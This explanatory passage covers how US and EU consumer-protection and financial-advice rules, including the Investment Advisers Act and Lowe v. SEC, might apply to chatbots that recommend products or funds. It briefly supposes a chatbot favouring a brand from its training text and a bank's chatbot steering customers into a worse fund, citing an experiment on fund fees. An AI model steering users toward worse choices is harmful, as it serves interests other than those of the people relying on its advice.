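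When a chatbot praises a brand because of its training text, there is no payment to disclose. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against unfair practices that mislead nobody, but only if they cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid. Buying a slightly worse pair of headphones on a chatbot's advice is unlikely to meet that test.

Financial advisers owe stricter duties. Under the US Investment Advisers Act of 1940, they must serve the client's best interest and disclose or avoid conflicts of interest. Brokers who recommend investments to ordinary customers must not put their own interests first. In the EU, a firm that gives personal investment advice must ask about the client's knowledge, finances, goals and ability to bear losses, and recommend only suitable products. These duties can apply even when bad advice is an honest mistake.

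The rules on financial advice apply to a regulated firm whether its advice comes from an employee or a chatbot. A bank that used a chatbot to steer customers into the worse of two funds, as in the experiment on fund fees, would therefore be in serious legal trouble. It is less clear whether a company such as OpenAI becomes an adviser when ChatGPT answers a question about savings. The US law covers people who are in the business of giving advice about securities for compensation, but it exempts genuine publications. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied that exemption to newsletters because their advice was impersonal.

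A chatbot that asks about someone's age, debts and plans before it suggests a fund is less like a newsletter, so developers who make their chatbot's advice more personal, and perhaps better, may be more likely to face regulation. A saver who types a one-line question into a general-purpose chatbot may get an answer based on almost none of the information that a European adviser would have to collect.
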